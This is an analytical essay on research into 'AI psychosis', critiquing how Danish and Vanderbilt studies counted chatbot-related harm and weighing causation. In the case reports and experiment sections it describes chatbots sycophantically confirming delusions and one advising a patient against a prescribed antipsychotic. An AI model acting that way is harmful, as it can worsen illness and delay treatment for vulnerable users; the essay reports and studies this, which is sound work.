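Percentage agreement is especially misleading for small categories. In 93.5 per cent of accounts, Morrin's raters agreed on whether the person had harmed someone else, yet kappa was only 0.27. Harm to others was rare, and most of the agreement came from accounts that plainly contained none. The same could happen with the five Aarhus patients with eating disorders. If each reader had picked out five patients, with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 116 of the 126, or 92 per cent, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

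High agreement, before or after discussion, would not show that the verdicts were right. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a tutorial for doctors, explains that these methods measure how closely raters agree, not whether their ratings are correct. McHugh notes that Cohen wrote that there is typically no criterion for the correctness of such judgements. Two readers who both expect chatbots to reinforce delusions can read a vague sentence the same way and both be wrong.

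Discussion can even make a count look more reliable than it is. When doctors review hospital records in pairs and talk over their differences, the two doctors in each pair agree much more with each other afterwards, but hardly more with doctors in other pairs. A third reader, like the one Bergson and colleagues used at the American hospital, adds another opinion but no new information about the patient.

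A better test would be to give the same 181 notes to a second pair of readers from another institution, preferably with no stake in the hypothesis, and see whether they also identify about 38 patients, and the same ones. For patients who consent, researchers could also compare the note with the saved conversation. This would show whether the chatbot had in fact "confirmed" a delusion when the readers judged that it had, though not whether it made anyone ill.

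## A second hospital search with different choices

In October 2026 a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, published another search of hospital records for harm from chatbots. Bergson and colleagues knew of one earlier analysis, from Denmark, but chose different search words, patients and categories. Their result therefore can't confirm or refute the figure of 38, but it gives an idea of how much such a figure depends on what researchers decide before they read the notes.

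Østergaard's team searched to test a hypothesis, whereas the Vanderbilt team searched because clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). But John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, recalls in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news and never saw one.

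### From 215,712 patients to 73

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint, describes a Vanderbilt search of 578,058 records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The notes ran from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026. A program first picked out patients whose notes contained an AI-related keyword, such as "ChatGPT" or "AI" (the full list is in an online supplement). The researchers then kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers read the remaining notes and removed incidental matches, which left 187 encounters with 73 patients, 48 of them male. The 73 patients had a median age of 32, and the oldest was 81.

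The 187 encounters and the 181 Danish notes are similar in number only by coincidence. Vanderbilt had fewer than three records per patient, compared with about 185 notes per patient in Denmark, so the two teams were counting different things. Bergson and colleagues extracted progress notes, which clinicians write to follow a patient's treatment, while the Danish search included every type of note.

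The article reports that the search narrowed 215,712 patients to 73, but it doesn't report how many patients matched a keyword or how many of those the diagnosis rule removed. The second number would be useful because the removed patients had other illnesses and notes that mentioned AI, and some of them may have suffered the kinds of harm that the Danish team found outside psychosis.

The two readers sorted the 73 patients into three groups. They put 17 in a neutral group, for uses such as looking up recipes with ChatGPT. Another 28 had AI psychosis, which the team defined as chatbot use that worsened psychosis. The last 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes didn't mention chatbot use. A woman who believes that an AI controls her thoughts would belong in this last group if her notes didn't say she used a chatbot.

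The 28 patients with AI psychosis make up 0.013 per cent of everyone who received mental health care, although only people with a psychotic disorder could be counted among the 28.

### What part did the chatbot play?

For the 28 patients with AI psychosis, two raters also judged what the chatbot had done. They used four roles that Torous had proposed with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, a member of a patient advisory board.

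| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Torous gives the Harvard Gazette an example of an amplifier. A patient is managing an established illness well until a chatbot keeps them up all night with a make-believe romance, and they begin to sleep less and withdraw from others. For the object role, he imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia, so the role is an awkward fit for a group defined by chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Six of the 28 patients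 in the group are assigned the object role.

The catalyst is probably what most people imagine when they hear "AI psychosis". Torous calls it the truest form, but also very hard to prove. The rater has to judge that the person was healthy before and would otherwise have stayed so. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, similarly says in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that in a single case it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging. The three catalyst cases are therefore best read as patients whose notes contained no sign of earlier symptoms.

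The "amplifier" category is also less clear than it looks. Torous uses it for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, and the chatbot had a different role, or none, in only ten of the 28 cases, so at least seven amplifier patients were in a first episode. The raters presumably thought these patients already had symptoms, but had not yet seen a psychiatrist about them, when the chatbot made them worse. A rater who dated the start of the symptoms a few weeks later could have classed some of the same patients as catalyst cases.

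Torous's example of a coauthor is the chatbot that encouraged a British teenager's plan to kill the Queen before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021. The raters found no such case at Vanderbilt, but this does not show that the role is rare. Whether a chatbot is a coauthor or an amplifier depends on how the conversation develops, which a clinical note may not record. A clinician who writes "ChatGPT agrees that he is being followed" has described an amplifier, even if the chatbot invented half of the conspiracy. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines AI-associated delusions as false beliefs that a person builds up together with a chatbot over sustained use, which makes the coauthor the central case.

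The raters agreed on 86.1 per cent of their decisions about the three groups and 83.3 per cent of those about roles, and a third person settled the rest. Neither percentage matches a whole number of patients out of 73 or 28, so the raters may have compared encounters instead (161 of 187 is 86.1 per cent). Bergson and colleagues don't report a kappa, but the final counts allow a rough estimate. Two raters who assigned the three groups at random in those proportions would agree about 35 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.79. For the roles, chance agreement is higher, at about 47 per cent, because amplifier is so common, and kappa is about 0.68. Both values are respectable, but two raters can easily agree on "amplifier" because the note contains nothing to suggest another role.

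### First episodes and a weak comparison

The main finding was that patients with AI psychosis were more often in a first psychotic episode than the other two groups. This was true of 17 of the 28 with AI psychosis (61 per cent), compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (18 per cent) and 8 of the 28 whose delusions involved AI but who had no documented use of it (29 per cent). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients find their new experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers".

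Some of the patients with a first episode of psychosis had earlier psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the 17 first-episode patients had too, presumably for something other than psychosis. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, though the table may include drugs that doctors started during the episode.

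Sheffield's explanation is plausible, but in it the psychosis comes before the chatbot use. A person has strange experiences and turns to a chatbot to make sense of them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often ask search engines questions related to their delusions, and that chatbots can replace search engines for this purpose. If so, first-episode patients would be common among chatbot users even if chatbots did no harm.

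The way patients were selected is a bigger problem. Patients entered the groups only if a clinician had written about AI, and clinicians write about it more often for some patients than for others. When someone arrives with a first psychosis, staff want to know what has changed in that person's life, so they are likely to write down months of nightly conversations with ChatGPT. They have less reason to record such conversations for a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years, because his delusions need no new explanation.

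Suppose that chatbots worsen psychosis in 100 first-episode patients and 100 long-standing ones, and that staff record the chatbot in 20 of the first group and 10 of the second. Two-thirds of the recorded cases would then be first episodes, about the proportion at Vanderbilt, although chatbots had harmed the two groups equally often. (The numbers are invented.)

Selective recording of this kind is common in medicine. *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* found that doctors' notes relate mainly to the diagnosis given at the consultation. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Cancer Patient Performance Status Documentation*, only 41 per cent of patients had a recorded score for how well they could function, and patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis were much more likely to have one. Anyone who studied only the patients with a score would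 overestimate how sick cancer patients are.

For the neutral group, the bias probably works in the other direction. A doctor doing an emergency assessment is unlikely to record that a patient asked a chatbot for a recipe, but it may come up with a therapist who sees the patient every other week. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* describes a related problem called "informed presence" bias, in which people who see doctors more often are more likely to receive various diagnoses. The neutral users at Vanderbilt seem to have been patients whom the staff knew well. Fourteen of the 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. None had a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis", which doctors often use until they can make a more exact diagnosis, while eight of the patients with AI psychosis did.

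The definitions may also have produced some of the difference. To count as AI psychosis, a patient's psychosis had to get worse in connection with a chatbot. Symptoms in a first episode are new, so they have got worse almost by definition, and any intensive chatbot use at the time looks connected to the worsening, while a stable patient who uses ChatGPT just as much is classed as neutral. Bergson helped to sort the patients into groups, assign the roles and identify the first episodes, and the article doesn't mention any attempt to keep these judgements separate.

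The numbers of patients are also small. The P value for the comparison with the 28 patients who had AI only in their delusions is 0.03. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. If one of the 17 first-episode patients had actually had an earlier episode, the P value would be 0.058. The difference from the neutral users is more robust, with a P value of 0.006.

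Small groups can also make real differences hard to detect. Bergson and colleagues report no significant difference in earlier psychiatric admissions, but 57 per cent of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had been admitted before, compared with 82 per cent of the 17 with neutral use. That 25-point gap could well be real, but the groups are too small to tell.

The researchers could have made a better comparison using Vanderbilt's records of all the other patients with psychotic disorders, whose notes never mention AI. They could have counted how many of those patients were in a first episode. This would not have removed the recording problem, but readers would know whether 61 per cent is unusual for the hospital.

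### Did GPT-4o make a difference?

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases (86 per cent) after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's known sycophancy, but that their design cannot establish causation. The 23 months after the release make up 57 per cent of the study period, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen there even at a constant rate.

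A constant rate isn't realistic either. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that ChatGPT had gained 800 million weekly users since its launch in 2022. If the monthly number of recorded cases rose in a straight line from zero at the start of the study period, the share of cases before a given date would be the square of the share of time that had passed. The first 17.4 of 40.5 months would contain (17.4 / 40.5)², or 18 per cent, of the cases. The remaining months would contain 82 per cent, or 23 of 28 cases, one fewer than the researchers found, without any change in how chatbots behave.

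Growing awareness among staff could produce the same curve. A clinician who has read a news story about chatbots and psychosis is more likely to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. Aarhus University says in its statement on the Danish study that this probably explains part of the increase there. Vanderbilt's notes continued for ten months after the Danish ones ended, and the subject was in the news during those months.

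It isn't clear how many of the 24 patients used GPT-4o. The notes named ChatGPT for only 15 of the 28, so at least nine of the 24 used another product or an unidentified one. ChatGPT has also run on models other than GPT-4o since May 2024. The experiment in which researchers sent ChatGPT psychotic messages covered GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, according to NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. In JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the confidence intervals for their rates of unsuitable replies overlapped. However, Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

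The dates of the neutral notes would help settle this. If about 86 per cent of them also came after May 2024, people were probably just using chatbots more, or staff were mentioning them more. If the neutral notes were spread evenly and only the harmful ones clustered after the release, GPT-4o would be a more likely cause. The article gives the timing only for AI psychosis.

### The two designs side by side

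| | Aarhus | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients searched | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Search words | "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings | AI-related keywords, including "ChatGPT" and "AI" |
| Diagnoses admitted | All | Psychotic disorders |
| Patients found | 126 with a matching note | 73 after removal of incidental matches |
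| Patients with suspected harm | 38, described by symptom | 28, described by the chatbot's role |
| AI in a delusion, no known use | No separate group reported | 28 patients |
| Constructive use | 32 patients | No such category |
| Comparison | None | Between the three groups |

How broadly each team could search depended on which patients it included. The search word "AI" matches too much text, but it also finds the patient who "talks to an AI at night", whom the Danish search would miss. Vanderbilt could use it more easily because its readers saw only the notes of patients with psychotic disorders. The Danish team included patients with any diagnosis and kept the reading manageable with a short list of search words.

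Vanderbilt's wider list of search terms seems to have been useful. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 54 per cent of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. The Danish search terms could therefore have missed up to 13 of them, depending on how many of the other patients' notes contained "chatbot". This is the closest thing to a measurement of what a search built around ChatGPT leaves out, but the figure does not carry over directly to Denmark, where the notes are in another language and end before many of ChatGPT's competitors became popular.

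Because of the diagnosis rule, Vanderbilt could find only one kind of harm. Only 11 of the 38 Danish patients had worsened delusions, and Vanderbilt's search would have missed those with eating disorders or compulsions unless they also had a psychotic disorder. The rule also depends on correct diagnoses, and *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* notes that doctors tend to diagnose schizophrenia less accurately than cancer, for which they have laboratory tests. The possible catalyst cases are probably the easiest to miss, because someone with no psychiatric history who has strange beliefs for three weeks and then recovers may never receive a psychotic diagnosis.

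Including every diagnosis gave the Danish team more categories and also let it count constructive uses. Vanderbilt classed anything that was not psychotic as "neutral", so a patient whom ChatGPT had persuaded to see a doctor would presumably be grouped with one who had asked it for a recipe.

Vanderbilt's best decision was to separate delusions about AI from the use of AI. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) goes back to James Tilly Matthews, who believed in 1810 that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. Later delusions involved radio, television and the internet, and some patients with delusions about the internet had never used it. In an American group of patients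 treated between 2016 and 2024, about half of those with delusions had one involving technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15 per cent a year.

So delusions about AI would be becoming more common now even if no chatbot had ever harmed anyone. The Vanderbilt search found 28 patients with such delusions and 28 with AI psychosis. A team that combined the two groups would have reported 56 cases. The Danish readers were looking for effects of chatbot *use*, so they should have left out patients who had only a delusion about AI. Neither the university nor Petrova says how many such patients there were, or whether the readers had a rule for them.

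This separation depends on how complete the notes are, however. "No documented use" can mean that the patient never used a chatbot, that nobody asked, or that the clinician knew and did not write it down. This matters most for the object role. Of the patients with delusions about AI, six had documented use and 28 did not. If clinicians failed to ask 13 of those 28 about chatbot use, the object role could have 19 patients and overtake the amplifier role. Bergson and colleagues list ascertainment bias among their limitations, meaning that staff notice or record some cases more readily than others. They also note that their data come from a single site and that their rating system has not been clinically validated.

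A third team could combine the two designs by including patients with any diagnosis, searching with Vanderbilt's wider list of words, and recording documented chatbot use separately from the symptoms and the chatbot's role, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. Reading the notes would take longer, but the team could report both the Danish and the Vanderbilt counts from the same patients, showing how much the choice of categories alone changes the number.

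## Whether the notes show that chatbots caused harm

A chatbot has harmed a patient if the patient would have been better off without it. Nobody can observe how the patient would have fared without the chatbot (the counterfactual), because the patient did use it. Aarhus University states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. Østergaard adds that such a link is difficult to prove and that researchers need to examine it "from many different angles".

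The counterfactual is also less definite than it sounds. Without ChatGPT, a patient might have gone to bed at eleven, or might have spent the night on an internet forum whose members shared the delusion. "Better off" can mean that the person would never have fallen ill, or only that the illness would have been milder. (The catalyst role that Bergson and colleagues looked for at Vanderbilt concerns the first possibility, and the amplifier role the second.)

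### Four explanations for one note

Suppose a nurse writes this about Anna, an invented 24-year-old with bipolar disorder: "Elated for two weeks. Sleeps three hours a night. Sits up with ChatGPT discussing her invention, which it calls revolutionary." The Aarhus readers would probably have counted Anna as potentially harmed, but at least four different histories could have led to the note.

In the first, ChatGPT made Anna worse by praising the invention. She stayed up to develop it, and the lost sleep worsened her mania. The chatbot may have had this effect even without the praise. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists disturbed sleep and social withdrawal among the ways chatbot use might raise the risk of psychosis, and a chatbot that gives sensible replies can also keep someone up all night.

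In the second history, the mania came first. People who are becoming manic sleep less, talk more and have grand ideas, and ChatGPT is available even in the middle of the night. The long chats are then a symptom of the illness. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produced the supposed cause.

The third possibility is confounding, where another factor drives both the chatbot use and the symptoms. Anna may have started taking amphetamines, which keep her awake and can also bring on mania. Or a break-up may have left her distressed and with fewer people to talk to. Age can also be a confounder. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that the early stage of many schizophrenia-spectrum disorders falls in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI the most, so some young people will, by coincidence, become psychotic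 during a period of heavy chatbot use. The same review notes that people at elevated risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways, which could reflect confounding or reverse causation.

In the fourth history, Anna's delusion incorporated whatever technology was available, as earlier delusions incorporated radio and television. Thirty years ago, she might have imagined a newsreader praising her invention. Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, told the Harvard Gazette that no one would reasonably say that radio or television makes people psychotic. But he also sees a difference, because he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, whereas a chatbot really does talk to its user. ChatGPT may well have called Anna's invention revolutionary.

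Several of these histories can be true at once. Perhaps an early mania led Anna to chat at night, and the chats then kept her awake longer and confirmed her ideas, making her more ill than she would otherwise have been. In that case, the chatbot would have harmed her even though it didn't start her illness. The important question would then be how much worse it made her, and the nurse's three sentences are not enough to estimate that.

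### What would strengthen a single case

Doctors face the same problem when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. They look for a few kinds of evidence that make one explanation more likely than the others. Checking Anna's case for each kind gives the following result.

| Evidence | What would point to the chatbot | What Anna's note contains |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Heavy use began before the symptoms | Use and symptoms together, with no start date for the use |
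| Content of the chats | Replies that confirm or extend the false belief | One reported word, "revolutionary" |
| Stopping | Symptoms ease when use stops and nothing else changes | Nothing |
| Resuming | Symptoms return when use resumes | Nothing |
| Other explanations | No drugs, missed medication, earlier episodes or severe strain | A diagnosis that could explain the mania by itself |

The rest of Anna's record could fill some of these gaps. Earlier notes may show that she described the same invention in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, or that she stopped taking lithium a month ago. Drug tests and nurses' records of her sleep would also help. A short note about a chatbot is often weak evidence, but the rest of the patient's file may contain good evidence about other explanations. Aarhus University does not report whether the researchers checked the wider records of the 38 patients for these.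 Anyone who repeats the study should check them and publish how many patients had a recent change of medication, a positive drug test or an earlier episode with the same symptoms.

The wider record is less useful for learning about the chatbot use itself, because staff seldom have a reason to write down when a patient started or stopped using a chatbot, or how many hours a day the patient spent on it.

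Evidence from patients who stop and then resume using a chatbot is hard to interpret, even when it exists. The woman in the first published case report by clinicians, who believed she could communicate with her dead brother, relapsed after she went back to the chatbot. But Augustin and colleagues note that she had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, and she was short of sleep before both episodes. Giving a patient the chatbot again to see whether the psychosis returns would be unethical.

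### Two patients whose chats survived

Two case reports from 2026 show how much a clinician can learn from the conversations. One is about the Danish student whom Østergaard and his colleagues described, and the other is about a British man in his thirties. Neither had a psychiatric history. Both became manic with grandiose delusions and gave their doctors logs of what ChatGPT had written, but the doctors reached different conclusions about the chatbot's role.

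About three months before his admission, the Danish student uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that it knew him and began writing to it much more. His family noticed a marked change in him about eight weeks before the admission, so this heavier use seems to have started roughly a month before anyone saw symptoms. In the log, ChatGPT's replies encouraged his ideas, connected them with world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. The log also changed the diagnosis. From the hospital notes alone, the doctors had been unsure whether he had a brief psychotic disorder or mania, and only the log made clear how grandiose his beliefs had been.

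Some other explanations for his mania are weak. He used no drugs apart from a little alcohol, and he had no family history of serious mental illness. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night for most of the period, which makes it less likely that late-night chatting triggered the mania by depriving him of sleep. However, he was under a lot of strain. He had a thesis to finish and a foot injury that kept him from exercising, a close relative was dying, and both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill. A first episode of mania can also occur without any chatbot, and uploading 200 pages of a diary may have been an early sign of the mania.

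His recovery doesn't show whether ChatGPT harmed him either. He kept writing to ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs, while the staff saw his delusions fade. He later said he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to be discharged. The case report doesn't give a date when he stopped using ChatGPT, so it can't show whether he got better after stopping.

The student is convinced that he would never have become ill without ChatGPT. Østergaard and his colleagues write that they "fully agree", although they acknowledge in the same discussion that they don't know what would have happened otherwise. Their view is a reasonable clinical judgement, since they know the patient and have read the log, but it rests largely on how well the story fits together. A person becoming manic for other reasons could have produced much the same log.

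The British patient, described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had taken about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT-4o, which told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and that his brain was not fried but "finally unboxed". When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT suggested that his willingness to seek help was evidence against his having it.

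These replies are at least as alarming as those the Danish student received, but this man's doctors, Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, considered the drugs the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot responded badly, but the man might have become just as ill without its replies, because ten grams of mushrooms followed by almost a week without sleep could explain the episode.

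A narrower effect is easier to trace. In the emergency department, doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine. The transcript contains advice from ChatGPT against taking it, and the man refused it, citing the chatbot's advice as an influence. The chatbot therefore quite probably delayed his treatment, whether or not it worsened his delusions. Hospital notes could also capture such an effect, because staff routinely record medication refusals and the reasons for them. Researchers might learn more about cause by searching notes for specific events like this than by judging whether an illness got worse.

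His improvement is as hard to interpret as the Danish student's. The hospital added "no ChatGPT" to his care plan, but over the same weeks he took olanzapine, slept with the help of medication, received psychological treatment and stayed away from drugs. Any of these could explain why he got better.

### A scale from drug safety

Drug-safety specialists have tried to make such judgements more consistent with scoring systems. The best known is the Naranjo scale from 1981, which has ten questions. In a completed *Naranjo causality scale for adverse drug reactions* for three patients, a reaction that appears after the drug was given adds two points, and one that appeared before subtracts one. Improvement on stopping the drug adds one point, and a return of the reaction on restarting adds two. The score falls by one if other causes could explain the reaction and rises by two if they could not.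 Unknown answers score zero. A total of 0 or below makes the drug a "doubtful" cause, 1 to 4 a "possible" one, 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite".

Nobody has validated the scale for chatbots, but it can be tried on the Danish student. He would get two points for timing and perhaps one because his delusions grew as the correspondence intensified, as if the dose had risen. The answers to the questions about stopping and resuming use are unknown. His doctors and a sceptic would disagree about whether the family illnesses and other strains count as possible causes. If they do, his total is 2 and ChatGPT is a "possible" cause, but otherwise the total is 5 and ChatGPT is a "probable" one.

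The scale fits poorly in other ways. It includes questions about a placebo and about toxic concentrations in the blood, which have no equivalent for a conversation. It gives a point if the patient improves after stopping the suspected cause, even if they started other treatments on the same day. According to Evidencio's online calculator, *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, the scale was meant for controlled trials and studies of new medicines, not for routine clinical practice.

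Expert opinion without a scoring system is not clearly better. In a comparison reported by Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, four experts judged whether a drug had caused various adverse events, and all four agreed in only 32 per cent of cases. They mostly marked the questions about stopping and restarting the drug as "not applicable". Those experts had trial data with known doses and dates, while the Aarhus readers had notes like Anna's.

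A scale would still be useful in a search of records, because it would show the number of patients, out of 38, for whom the answers about timing, stopping and resuming were unknown.

### How chatbots reply to psychotic messages

Experiments can test one part of the causal explanation, that chatbots confirm delusions, without involving patients. If chatbots reliably challenged delusions instead, the first explanation of Anna's note would be much weaker.

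The best-known test appears in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which Elaine Shen and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They based 79 messages on a standard interview for assessing psychosis risk, covering delusions, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each with a control message of similar length and structure but without psychotic content. In August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, which gave 474 replies. Two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it. When their ratings differed by one step, the researchers used the milder one.

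With GPT-5 Auto, the paid default at the time, the odds of a response being rated less appropriate were 9 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages. They were 14 times as high with GPT-4o and 43 times as high with the free version. News reports also give 26 for the free version, as in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026). Both numbers are correct. According to the preprint's abstract, 43 comes from analysing the free version alone and 26 from analysing all three versions together. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 18 to 113 and 12 to 54, overlap widely.

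Neither number means "times more likely", because odds are not probabilities. If 5 per cent of control messages and 58 per cent of psychotic messages got a poor reply, the odds would differ by a factor of 26, but a poor reply would be only about 12 times as likely. (These percentages are invented.)

A ChatGPT reply could also be rated poorly without confirming a delusion, for example if it ignored the delusion. Psychiatric News reports that a good reply has several parts, including recognising the psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and pointing to help, and that the researchers plan to assess these separately. But each test consisted of a single message in a new session. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that this may underestimate the problem, since many reported cases involved very long conversations.

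Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested how a long conversation affects chatbots' replies to a delusional user. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5. The team then gave the transcript to five models as if it were their own earlier conversation, and added a test message, such as Lee proposing to stop his medication or cut off his family. Each model answered 12 such messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. It answered four more with the full history only. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

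| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without any history to 2.12 with the full conversation. When Lee asked whether he might be unwell, it responded that the glitches were real. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history because they used the earlier turns as evidence that Lee was ill. Even the risky models seldom flattered users openly. More often they responded as if the delusion were true, so a patient might not think to tell a nurse that the chatbot had agreed with anything.

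Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply per model for nearly every combination of message and history, and Lee's story is only one of many possible delusions. They also reached the models through a programming interface rather than the chat window that patients use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found large differences between the two. In the chat window, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, a difference that Shen's team had not found with single messages.

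Chatbots' replies to test messages can also be milder than their replies to real patients. All five models told Lee to consult his prescriber before stopping his medication, whereas ChatGPT-4o advised the British patient against a drug that his doctors had just prescribed. The versions may have differed, since Nicholls and colleagues used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on test messages alone.

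Newer tests suggest the problem persists. In *DelusionEval* (2026), which uses 677 histories built from real users' conversations, current chatbots still produced the kinds of replies seen in delusional spirals. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares simulated users who are distressed with equally distressed users who are also deluded. When openly available models offered emotional support to the deluded users, 73 to 81 per cent of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28 to 38 per cent for users who were only distressed.

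The GPT-4o results matter most for the Aarhus patients, because their records end in June 2025, before every other model in the table was released. The experiments make it quite believable that some of the 38 received replies that confirmed their delusions. But the experiments measure text, and Nicholls and colleagues write that they could not measure the effect on real users, so they don't show that such replies made anyone's illness worse. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that flattering, agreeable replies make people more certain of their beliefs, but becoming more certain is very different from becoming psychotic. They also report that in the 19 users' chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot endorsed a delusion. That may partly be because the most absorbed users probably both invite more endorsement and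 write for longer.

### How the claim about cause grew

The university's statement opens with the claim that the new study shows people with mental illness who use chatbots risk getting worse. The sentence saying that the study did not document a direct causal relationship comes much later, so a journalist who read only the beginning could easily have missed it.

Petrova stayed close to the evidence, with a headline that "links" ChatGPT to worsened symptoms and an opening sentence that says chatbots "may be" worsening them. Dupré was similarly careful in the body of her article, writing that chatbot use "appeared to" worsen symptoms. The "can cause" in her headline is a weaker claim than it looks, since it would be true if chatbots had made a single person worse. That may well be true, but the notes can't establish it for any of the 38 patients, so the headline's "research finds" overstates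 the evidence.

Fortune (2026) altered the claim differently. It wrote cautiously that chatbots "may" worsen symptoms, but reported Østergaard as warning that they are "designed to target those most vulnerable". He says nothing like this in the university's statement, only that chatbots have an inherent tendency to validate users' beliefs. That tendency is dangerous for some people even if nobody designed it to target them, and the notes contain no evidence of what the developers intended.

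### Is it enough to call chatbots risky?

In the same statement, Østergaard argues that "we now know enough to say that use of AI chatbots is risky" for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he urges caution. This is consistent with admitting that the study does not prove chatbots caused harm, because people can reasonably call something risky, and act on that, before anyone has proved that it does harm.

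The argument for caution is that several kinds of evidence, though imperfect, all suggest harm. Clinicians' notes describe patients who seemed to get worse, the experiments show that widely used chatbots often responded badly to psychotic messages, and the surviving logs show that patients received such replies while psychotic. The possible harm includes hospital admission and suicide, while asking a patient about chatbots takes a minute. If a few weeks without late-night chats had even a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a relapse, most patients and doctors would probably think it worth trying.

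The British hospital reasoned similarly. Its staff restricted the patient's use of ChatGPT although they considered its role unconfirmed. They recognised that this limited his right to receive information, but considered it justified because he lacked the capacity at the time to decide about his chatbot use. They kept the restriction temporary and reviewed it regularly. After he left the ward, it continued with his consent.

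Sceptics can reply that the evidence is thin and less independent than it looks. Doctors and journalists have influenced each other, and many of the articles repeat the same few cases. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in the scoping review, six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on invented users. Augustin and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, write that no reported case has established a causal relationship. Torous is comfortable calling chatbots a very rare trigger of psychosis, but he worries that people who apply the "AI psychosis" label to every case involving AI will draw attention away from the patients it accurately describes.

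Caution also has drawbacks. Almost as many patients in the Aarhus notes seemed to use chatbots constructively as seemed to be harmed, and some of the constructive users were lonely. A general warning could lead them to give up something that helps them or to hide their chatbot use from staff. Chatbots also behaved very differently with Lee, so advice that treats them all alike will be too strict for some and perhaps too lenient for others.

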